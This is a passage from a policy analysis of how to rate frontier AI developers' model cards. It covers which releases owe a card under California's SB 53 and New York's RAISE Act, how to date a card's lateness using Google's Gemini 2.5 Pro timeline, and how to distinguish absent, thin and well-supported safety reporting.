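Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet this law and European rules, gives no explicit test. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it might need to update its reports under EU law if further training materially changes a model's capabilities or new integrations materially increase its risk.

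New York's law now has the same trigger as California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, deployment and a large developer almost word for word, and it also lets developers define "substantially modified" in their own frameworks. The original RAISE Act did not require a transparency report, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date.

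The amendments also narrowed the law. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the earlier New York text covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The final text doesn't mention them. Maldonado argues that such models can inherit much of the larger model's behavior with a fraction of the compute, so two models with identical abilities may fall under different rules.

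The 10^26 figure may change. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition. A rater that uses the legal threshold should therefore state which year's version it applies.

### GPT-4.1 under each trigger

Neither law was in force in April 2025, and GPT-4.1 would probably have fallen outside both anyway. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but an OpenAI developer has said that the company made the standard GPT-4.1 by changing the later stages of training on the older pretrained model behind GPT-4o. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, well after GPT-4o came out. GPT-4.1 would therefore have needed a very large amount of additional training to pass that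 threshold. The clause on substantial modification wouldn't have applied either, because it covers only modified versions of frontier models, and GPT-4o was probably not one.

| Trigger | Did OpenAI owe a card for GPT-4.1? |
|---|---|
| Developer's label | No |
| White House scope, frontier at time of release | Probably not |
| White House scope, frontier as of July 2023 | Yes |
| Capability gain over GPT-4o | Yes |
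| Capability gain over OpenAI's best model | Unclear; results differ by test |
| More than 10^26 training operations (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Probably not |
| Public availability | Yes, from the API launch |
| Substantial modification of any public model | Yes, on any ordinary meaning |

OpenAI's decision to start with the API makes no difference under most of these rules. API customers are third parties using the model, so an API launch counts as a deployment under the California and New York definitions.

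The best trigger for a scorecard is public availability of a new or substantially modified model, with no compute threshold. Raters can apply it from public announcements. A rater that has already chosen which large developers to compare has less need for a threshold than legislators, who have good reasons to spare small companies a legal duty backed by fines. However, raters must judge for themselves which modifications are substantial. New training that the developer advertises as an improvement should count, but a change to the model's standing instructions usually should not.

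### Variants, modes, products and open weights

**Smaller variants.** A developer often launches a large model with cheaper versions, and one card can cover them all if it gives results for each. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers both GPT-Live-1, the default voice model for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users. Raters should not exempt the smaller versions, because they may reach more people. OpenAI gave every ChatGPT user GPT-4.1 mini but limited the full GPT-4.1 to subscribers. A variant launched separately should have its own card or addendum, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers one member of the GPT-5.5 family.

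**Higher-effort modes.** Many models can spend more computation on a question before answering. A new setting that allows this may involve no training, so a rule based on training compute would miss it. Yet Maldonado notes that much of the computation reasoning models use goes to answering queries. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can reveal some that one round of testing missed. If the original card reports tests at the highest available setting, the developer owes nothing new. If the developer later adds a stronger setting, it should publish an addendum with new test results.

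**Products built on an existing model.** A scorecard should count a product as a new release when it gives the model new ways to act. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, combined a remote browser, a terminal and access to users' outside accounts. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a new model in the same family as o3. If OpenAI had put the same tools around an unchanged o3, SB 53 might not have required a report, even though a system that can act on a user's accounts creates risks that a chatbot does not. The case for counting GPT-4.1's move into ChatGPT as a new release is weaker. The move brought a new audience and different surrounding safeguards, but a good card from April would have needed only a short update in May.

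**Open-weight releases.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The case for a card at release is therefore especially strong. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying, but the compute threshold still applies. Raters should also look past a document's title. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is a technical report on two open-weight models that classify content, but it serves the same purpose as a card because it gives results on jailbreaks, disallowed content and other safety tests. A company that later fine-tunes someone else's open model becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it uses enough computing power itself to meet the threshold.

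### The denominator

The rule for which releases are owed a card determines the denominator of a developer's failure rate. Two missing cards give a developer a failure rate of 50% if it owed four cards, but only 10% if it owed twenty.

Seven of OpenAI's launches from February to November 2025 illustrate this: GPT-4.5, the GPT-4.1 family, o3 with o4-mini, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, gpt-oss-safeguard and GPT-5.1. Of these, only the GPT-4.1 family lacks a card, if the technical report for gpt-oss-safeguard counts as one.

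| What counts as an owed release | Owed | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each launch | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Each launch, except models OpenAI calls non-frontier | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Each named model, with variants counted separately | 12 | 3 | 25% |

A threshold of 10^26 operations might leave only one or two of these launches on the list, which would give OpenAI a perfect record based on almost no evidence. A company's share of missing cards could also fall over time just because more of its routine releases cross the threshold. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

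Ratings that judge a company by its flagship count only one release. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, draws on the card for o3 and o4-mini, so the missing GPT-4.1 card does not affect the rating.

Percentages can also mislead. A company could raise its percentage by publishing short cards for trivial updates, and a percentage gives a missing card for a flagship the same weight as one for a minor variant, even though the flagship's card matters more. Counting launches rather than individual models limits the first problem, because a developer gains nothing by splitting a family into many models. To address the second, a rater can list all the releases owed a card beside the score and mark those without one, so readers can see whether the most important releases are missing cards.

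## When a card counts as late

When a rater requires a card for a release, the card's lateness is the number of days between the release and the card's publication. Both dates are open to dispute because developers often release a model in stages and document it in stages too.

A rater could measure the delay from the first day that any member of the public can use the model, the day paying customers get it, the day it reaches the API, or general availability, when the developer drops labels such as "preview" and offers the model as a finished product. The delay could end with the first document of any kind, the first with safety results, or the full report. These choices don't matter when a company publishes everything on launch day. Depending on the dates chosen, the card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was either three weeks late or at least three weeks early.

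### The Gemini 2.5 Pro timeline

Google released the model on March 25, 2025, as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Anyone could use it for free from that day, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by the activist group PauseAI. Google said the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins" but published no safety results. Its announcement did not contain the word "safety", as Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out within days. By early April, TIME later reported, Google had opened the model to everyone on its free plan, hundreds of millions of people. The company wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

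On April 2, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the wait to TechCrunch by saying that the release was "experimental" and meant to collect feedback before the production launch. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results in a card at that launch. There was still no card on April 9, when Fortune published Nolan and Kahn (2025), *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

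Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, the date on its cover. By then Google was calling the model a "preview". The card had a few safety results but none from tests of dangerous capabilities. Google promised a report on those tests "soon" and a longer technical report after the whole 2.5 series became generally available. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson calling any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

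On April 28, Google added the dangerous-capability results. TIME reports that they showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The revised card mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google revised the card again on May 9 to cover a new version of the model. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated June 17.

The dispute revived on August 29, when PauseAI's British branch released an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians. (The letter's web page now lists 63.) In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, they called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to:

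- count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models;
- name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from the Seoul summit. It said the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among those that had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google told TIME it shared the model with the institute only after the March 25 release.

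### Late by one clock, early by another

The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* still described general availability as a future event. That is enough to compare the two ways of measuring lateness.

| Clock starts | First card (April 16) | Dangerous-capability results (April 28) | Technical report (June 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access, March 25 | 22 days late | 34 days late | 84 days late |
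| General availability, after May 9 | At least 23 days early | At least 11 days early | Under 39 days late, if late at all |

Lateness is better measured from public access than from general availability, because users first need the card when they can use the model. The developer also decides when to declare general availability, so a company could leave a "preview" label on a popular model for a year without its card counting as late.

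Measuring lateness from the date a later group of users gets access creates a similar loophole. OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, 30 days after the API launch. A rater who accepted the hub's scores in place of a card would count them as late if measuring from the API launch, but on time if measuring from the ChatGPT release.

A scorecard should count a card's delay from the day the model became publicly available, meaning that people could get it without the developer selecting them, whether for free, by subscription or through the API.

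Raters should measure the delay up to the first public document that reports results of safety tests on the model. If any document were enough, a company could post benchmark scores on launch day and fill in the safety section later. Requiring the full report would be too strict for Google, which told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a more complete safety report only "once per model family". Google would then be late with almost every new family, however good its first card was.

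By this rule, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 22 days late. The April 16 card qualifies because it included some automated safety results, although a rater may still lower its score for lack of detail. Recording the later dates is also useful because 12 more days passed before anyone outside Google could read the dangerous-capability results.

### Whether "experimental" excuses the delay

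Google's defense is worth considering because releasing a model gradually can be a safety measure. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025; safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues) lists staged access, such as limiting a model to vetted users at first, as an example of a safety mitigation. Measuring a card's delay from the date the first outside tester got access would penalize developers for this kind of caution.

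A trial model may also change before its full launch, which would make an early card out of date. For example, Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and told developers in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* announcement that requests for the old version would go to the new one.

Staged access is cautious because it limits who can use a model. With the March release, however, Google gave the model to anyone who wanted it and then promoted it to its free users. The parliamentarians wrote that once anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

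Google's account of its testing also weakens the excuse. If the company had finished its safety tests before March 25, as Doshi and the spokesperson said, it didn't need user feedback to write up the results. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suspected that Google had not finished testing. He also suggested that it might have a new policy of withholding results until full release. Doshi's comments fit the second explanation better, but outsiders can't verify when Google ran its tests.

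The model seems not to have changed when Google renamed it from "experimental" to "preview". Google's April card for the "preview" gives benchmark results from the experimental version of March 25. In a footnote to the May card, Google explained that it would now call the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" instead of "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". Google could therefore have published a card with the same results at the March release. It handled later changes in May by adding the new version's results to the existing card.

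Google deserves credit for publishing the card at least 23 days before general availability, but this also shows that a card can come out while a model is still in preview.

The bigger problem with the "experimental" excuse is that some models never leave that stage. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released "as an experimental model only". If a card is due only at the production launch, a model that stays experimental never needs one, no matter how many people use it.

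A rater should ignore labels such as "experimental", "preview" and "beta" and check who could get access to the model. A card's delay counts from a preview release that anyone can join, but not from a closed test with selected users.

### Whether Google broke its promises

A card can be late under a rater's rule without the developer having broken a promise. Nolan and Kahn argued that the White House commitments almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google advertised the model as ahead of its rivals. They also cited a voluntary G7 code from October 2023, under which Google agreed to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of its advanced systems.

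This charge was serious while no card existed. Once Google published the card on April 16, the complaint was about its timing and content. The White House commitments set no deadline, so Google could reasonably say that it had kept the reporting promise, though late.

PauseAI makes a similar distinction in its background paper. It accuses Google of violating only "the spirit" of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, because the model card was late and didn't mention outside testing. It says Google "explicitly" violated the commitments by refusing to tell reporters whether governments had taken part in testing. This second accusation is stronger because the Seoul signatories promised to explain how outside actors, including governments, are involved.

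The meaning of "deployment" also affects whether the UK AI Security Institute received the model before it was deployed. If Google deployed the model on March 25, the institute received it only afterward, but if deployment means general availability, the institute may have tested it in time. The clear definition that the parliamentarians requested would therefore help answer this question as well as settle when a card is due.

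### Legal deadlines and grace periods

Lawmakers have since set the deadlines that the voluntary promises lacked. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). It allows no grace period after release in which a card would still count as on time. The omission looks deliberate, because the same section gives large developers 30 days to publish changes to their safety frameworks. According to National Law Review, the reporting duty is already in effect.

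SB 53 has no specific exception for previews. A company might still argue that an experimental release falls under the law's exemption for development and evaluation access because it is meant to gather feedback. That argument would be hard to defend for a free product with hundreds of millions of users.

The EU Code of Practice allows some delay. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the European AI Office, the regulator, a detailed Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days later, but only if:

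- the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith;
- the company provides an interim report without delay.

In the interim report, the company must explain its most important judgments: why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also tell the regulator about anything in the model's development or use that materially changes the wider risk landscape. The extra time is for supporting material, such as full test results and descriptions of safeguards.

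However, the Model Report goes to the AI Office and is not a public card. The Code requires companies to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it sets no deadline for publication. A signatory could submit its report on time and publish the summary months later without missing any deadline in the Code.

If the EU's 15-day limit had applied to public cards in the spring of 2025, Google would have missed it by one day with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published the card on April 16, the 16th weekday after the model's release. Google would also have needed to publish an interim report in March. Under California's standard, the card would have been 22 days late.

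Neither rule applied at the time. The Code was published in July 2025, and according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU obligations it addresses took effect that August. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

California's standard suits a scorecard better than the Code's grace period because it applies to a public document, while the grace period applies to a confidential one. A tolerance of a day or two would be reasonable, since it prevents disputes over time zones and broken links and does users little harm. A rater who wants to allow more time should adopt both the EU's number of days and its condition, by requiring the developer to publish at least a short explanation on release day of why it judged the model safe.

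### Earlier delays and more recent practice

OpenAI published cards late before Google did. When it released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, it stated that the model did not exceed "medium" risk in any category of its Preparedness Framework. In late July it added a short scorecard to its website, with one overall rating but no breakdown by category. OpenAI published the system card, which included test results, in early August, about 12 weeks after release. A rater who accepted the launch-day statement as documentation would have recorded no delay.

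OpenAI released Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but didn't publish its safety report until 22 days after the release, by TIME's count. A Transformer journalist got some information about the tests by asking OpenAI. A private answer to a journalist shouldn't end the delay, because other users can't read it.

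OpenAI's delay with deep research was exactly as long as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the parliamentarians wrote only to Google. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. Raters need a fixed rule partly because the amount of public criticism a company receives can depend on where it has its offices.

The table counts from public access to the first card.

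| Release | Public access | Card | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Early August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 22 days later | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | By April 17, 2025 | 1 day at most |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | By November 11, 2026 | 2 days at most |

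The upper limits in the table come from the first outside reports of a card. For example, Mowshowitz had reviewed the Fable 5.2 card by November 11, but Anthropic may well have published it on launch day. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the same day Google finally published its Gemini card, so a leading developer could have published promptly that spring.

Six releases are too few to show that delays have become rarer. For other major 2026 models, a card's date doesn't show whether it was late unless the model's release date is also known. Google DeepMind's list dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card February 19 and the Gemini 4 Argon card October 13, but it gives no release dates, and even its card dates need careful reading.

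### Proving when a card appeared

A company that loses points for lateness may contest the dates, so a rater needs evidence of when the model was released and when its card was first published. The launch announcement usually establishes the release date, and SB 53 will help because the transparency report must include that date. The card's publication date is harder to establish because developers often replace a card with a newer version at the same web address.

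The original Gemini card shows how a rater can work out when a card was published. PauseAI's paper links to a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages that records when it saved each copy. It saved this one at 04:41 Universal Time on April 17, which was still the evening of April 16 in California. That proves only that the card existed by then. Nolan and Kahn reported on April 9 that Google had published no card, so it appeared between April 9 and April 16. The date on its cover narrows this to April 16.

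A second capture, from May 2, contains the revised card, but it shows only that Google had made the revision by then. PauseAI and TIME give the more precise date of April 28.

Two archive captures taken close together can give strong evidence of when a card was published, without any help from the company. For GPT-4o, the archive's July 24, 2024 copy of OpenAI's page had no risk scorecard, but the July 26 copy did. The scorecard was marked "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the model's release. OpenAI may have meant the date of its internal assessment, but a rater who took it as the publication date would have credited the company with publishing early, when the scorecard actually appeared more than ten weeks after release.

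"Last updated" lines can also make a company's delay look longer than it was. The cover of Google's May version of the Gemini card gives only the date of the update, May 9, and Google DeepMind's list gives June 27. A rater who mistook these for publication dates would calculate a delay of 45 or 94 days instead of 22. The list's date column is headed "Published or updated date", but every dated entry begins with "Updated".

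A line that gives only the date of a card's latest update can show that the card was on time, but not that it was late. The company must have published the first version on or before that date. If Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on or after February 19, 2026, the line on the list shows that its card was on time, assuming the line is accurate. If Google released the model earlier, the card might have been late, or Google might have published it promptly and corrected it afterward.

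A changelog lists each version of a document with its date and what changed, so the original date survives later edits. The EU Code requires one, with version numbers, in every updated Model Report. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 lists its corrections by date. Because companies keep their own changelogs, a careful rater will check them against archived copies when a few days would change the score.

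Press reports are useful for showing that a card was missing but less reliable for exact dates. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) dates the longer Gemini report to late June, but the report's first page is dated June 17. Nolan and TIME both put the Seoul summit in February 2024, three months too early. The parliamentarians' letter says the first Gemini card came "a month later", which overstates the delay by about a week.

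Raters can avoid most of this reconstruction by archiving the developer's model page and card list on the day of each release, even if there is no card to save. The evidence they most often lack is a dated copy of the list showing that the new model wasn't on it, and they can't create that copy later.

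## Telling an absent card from a thin one

Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 2025, but critics kept complaining because it contained so little. A scorecard needs more than two categories to score a card like this. If a rater records only whether a card exists, Google gets the same credit as a company that publishes two hundred pages of test results. If the rater treats a poor card as no card, Google gets no credit for publishing one.

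### Four states

| State | Test |
|---|---|
| Absent | The developer has published no document on the model's uses, limits and safety. |
| No results | A document exists, but it does not report what any safety test of this model found. |
| Unexplained results | The document reports findings, but an informed reader can't tell how the developer got them or why they imply that the model is safe. |
| Supported conclusions | An informed reader can follow the reasoning from the tests to each safety conclusion and see roughly what result would have changed it. |

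Cards with no results or unexplained results are both thin.

GPT-4.1 had no card at launch, because a launch announcement full of capability benchmarks doesn't count as one. A result describes what happened in a test, for example that a model solved 4 of 12 hard hacking challenges. A developer's assurance that it tested the model is not a result. Neither is a bare verdict, such as OpenAI's statement when it released GPT-4o that the model's risk was no higher than "medium", because readers have nothing to check it against.

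A conclusion can be supported in this sense and still be wrong. If a developer explains a weak argument clearly enough for outsiders to reject it, the card contains the information they need.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar scale to 186 reports that developers published at release, grading each on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant no information, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.72, compared with 2.62 for evaluations by outsiders. As in Wang and colleagues' study, a 0 could mean either that the document was missing or that it skipped the topic.

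The grades for Gemini 2.5 show why a rater should judge each risk separately. Google got a 3 on privacy, 1s on bias and sensitive content, and 0s on the other four. The average of about 0.7 doesn't show how much better Google's privacy reporting was than the rest.

### Why page count is a poor test

Google's April card was short, at seven numbered pages (Kahn and Nolan described it as six), but length is a poor guide to quality. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier AI Safety Index, credits two companies' reporting on automated AI research with a "high level of detail", although one used 13 pages and the other three.

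A card's length also depends on how the company divides its documents. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) refers readers to a technical report for details, and the company published a separate *Frontier Safety Framework Report* for Gemini 3 Pro. A rater should read all the linked documents together and note any that concern an older model.

Developers could also easily meet a page target with padding. Google's short April card still included a full-page table of benchmark scores and a paragraph praising the company's chips.

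### What the April card contained

In the April card, Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro's inputs, outputs, architecture and training data in general terms. It gave five safety scores from automated tests, all relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points on text, 2.1 points across other languages and 4.2 points on images. The model's tone when refusing requests and its ability to follow instructions safely both improved.

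Google did not give the underlying rates, so a drop of 3.6 points could mean a fall from 40% to 36.4% or from 4% to 0.4%. A business choosing a model would see those two results very differently. The main safety limitations Google disclosed were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

The card lacked dangerous-capability results and did not mention testers from outside the company. Google did refer to evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team", but later described their work as internal.

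Gülen (2025) reported two critics' objections in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that the report contained so little information, and came out so late, that it was impossible to verify Google's safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model announced that February.

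According to Gülen, both critics also complained that Google had not mentioned its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Google did say it had run tests under that framework, but it didn't report the results.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager" and wanted to see, for example, what happened when testers tried to get bioweapon instructions out of the model.

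Bankston also worried about Google's plan to report in stages, with a full report only once per model family. Specialized versions of a model might then get no safety results of their own, even though further training can change a model's behavior significantly.

Staged reporting is reasonable for material that takes months to write up. But Google postponed the results on severe risks, which matter most for judging whether it should have released the model.

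### What the later documents added

Google's revised card, which had grown to 17 pages by May 9, included a safety warning that the April version had left out. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of them, but it had passed the early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it was testing more often and speeding up its safeguards.

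Google also said that it runs these tests at regular intervals and when capabilities jump, not before every release. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. In April, Google wrote that a range of safety tests took place "prior to release", but in May it dropped those words from the same sentence. That may be ordinary editing, but it makes it less clear whether the tests came before the release.

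The safety scores changed too. Google rescored the March model with new tests for the May card, then published figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro again in June. All the scores are percentage-point differences from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Measure | April card, March model | May card, March model | June report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text violations (lower is better) | -3.6 | -7.0 | -0.9 |
| Multilingual violations (lower is better) | -2.1 | -2.1 | -3.5 |
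| Image violations (lower is better) | -4.2 | -0.8 | +1.8 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +5.7 | +5.7 | +18.4 |
| Safe instruction following (higher is better) | +12.6 | +4.3 | +14.8 |

Google warned that scores from its old and new tests were not comparable. The model's result on images changed from safer than its predecessor to slightly less safe, although Google's staff found that most of the flagged answers were false alarms or minor violations. Because Google gave results without a method, readers can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the tests.

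Google explained much of the missing method in the June technical report. For the hacking tests, it let the model run commands and gave it 10 to 50 attempts at each challenge, counting the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. The model solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in one set. Google also finally published actual violation rates. Under automated attack, the rate for dangerous content was 24.3%, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

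Google also summarized the work of outside testers but did not name them. They tested the May 6 version, so their findings could not have informed the March release, and they did not test the final model. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, the campaign paper behind the parliamentarians' letter, complains that none of Google's reports states whether governments took part. That is slightly too strong, because Google wrote in describing its general process that it brings in "a government body" for models with major new capabilities, though it didn't say which body or what it tested.

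Applying the four states to each risk gives this result:

| Risk | April 16 card | May 9 card | June 17 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Unexplained results | Unexplained results | Unexplained results |
| Chemical and biological weapons | No results | Unexplained results | Unexplained results |
| Cyberattacks | No results | Unexplained results | Unexplained results |
| Automated AI research | No results | Unexplained results | Supported conclusions |
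| Scheming | No results | Unexplained results | Unexplained results |

The June rating for automated AI research is a close call. Google gave the time limits and number of runs, compared the model with human experts, and explained that it had set its warning threshold above human performance because the tasks were short and needed little background knowledge. It did not publish the threshold, but readers had enough information to disagree with it.

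### Results that do not support the conclusion

Other leading developers also struggled to reach the top state in 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, started a second site, AISafetyClaims.org, to examine companies' dangerous-capability tests. Its launch post, *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals*, and a follow-up, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, appeared before Google's June report.

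Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies published test results without explaining why those results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and was close to the ceiling on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its "High" risk threshold, without saying what score would have changed that conclusion. Google published scores on six multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than an earlier model, which had already broken into two of them.

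Stein-Perlman also criticized elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's testing but had scored 0.51 in METR's. Google's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on such tasks rose from about 0.15 to about 0.73 when Google recalculated it to allow for several attempts. In the May card, Google published the higher figure but left in a statement that the model performed at roughly 10–30% of human expert level.

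These are the readings of one critic, Stein-Perlman, who describes the examples as cherry-picked. One commenter asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. But Stein-Perlman's basic request is only that companies publish their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds. A rater can check for all three without deciding how dangerous the model is. For chemical and biological tests, raters also have an existing reporting standard, STREAM, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses to compare recent releases.

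The evidence a card needs also depends on the company's argument. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and had started arguing that filters and security would prevent misuse. To support that argument, a card has to show how well the safeguards work, which tests of the model's knowledge can't do.

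### The AI Transparency Atlas

Judging arguments takes experts and time. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) describes a much cheaper automated system, which scored the documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale with eight sections for less than $3 in total.

| Section | Points | Items worth the most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception, 4 each |
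| Critical risk | 20 | Weapons and cyber risk, 5 each |
| Model details | 15 | Architecture, 4 |
| Model data | 15 | Training dataset, 7 |
| Intended use | 10 | Main intended uses, 5 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Three items, 2 each |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware and software, 2 each |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | One item |

Mamirov and colleagues describe the framework as having 23 subsections, but their table of weights lists 36. For each subsection, the system searches the public web, has three language models label the findings "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and uses the majority label. A model earns no points for an absent subsection and fewer for a superficial mention than for a detailed account, but the paper doesn't say how many fewer.

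The paper covers the documents for five frontier models, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, but reports only average scores by provider. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta averaged about 80%, and smaller providers got between 40% and 65%. OpenAI is not among the named leaders, even though the paper describes GPT-5's safety-evaluation sections as the most extensive of the five. Weaker documentation for other OpenAI models may have lowered its average.

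The 50 models lost the most points on deception, 148 of a possible 200 (4 per model), or 74%. Such gaps are easier to see in a weighted score than in a plain count of sections.

The high score for xAI is a reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D- for risk assessment based on its Grok 4.1 card, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index ranked the company joint last. The ratings measure different things, but a method that puts xAI level with Anthropic probably gives too much credit for covering a topic and too little for testing it well, because a detailed description of a weak test can earn full marks.

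Some of the weights are also odd. Red-teaming results are worth 1 point, while the model's token count is worth 2.

Automation adds its own errors, since the search can miss a document and three language models can make the same mistake. In a related survey of model cards, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about usage, so relevant passages are easy to overlook. They report no comparison with human graders. Humans find this difficult too. Wang and colleagues' two graders disagreed on about a quarter of their simpler yes-or-no scores.

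Mamirov and colleagues accept that companies might write to raise their scores, but expect the "Detailed" label and comparisons between companies to limit this. Their system is most useful for finding gaps that a person should then check.

### An absent field as a claim not made

The database in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 reported test results. It shows readers which details are missing but gives no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings.

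In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition says its project treats each published evaluation as a claim and "every absent field as a claim not made". The project leaves those fields empty and does not estimate their contents.

Under this principle, a missing cyber result means only that the company has made no public claim about the model's cyber risk, so nobody can rely on one. The coalition does not regard such a gap as an error. A scorecard can count it as a lapse, but only if the company was obliged to publish a card for that release.

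The project does not follow its own principle perfectly. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* describes missing information as a claim "deliberately not made", while Reuel and colleagues allow that the developer may not have recorded it. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened. The site also shows a "Documented" percentage for each model. The coalition asks developers to treat a low figure as "a backlog, not a verdict", but readers comparing two models may well take it as a grade.

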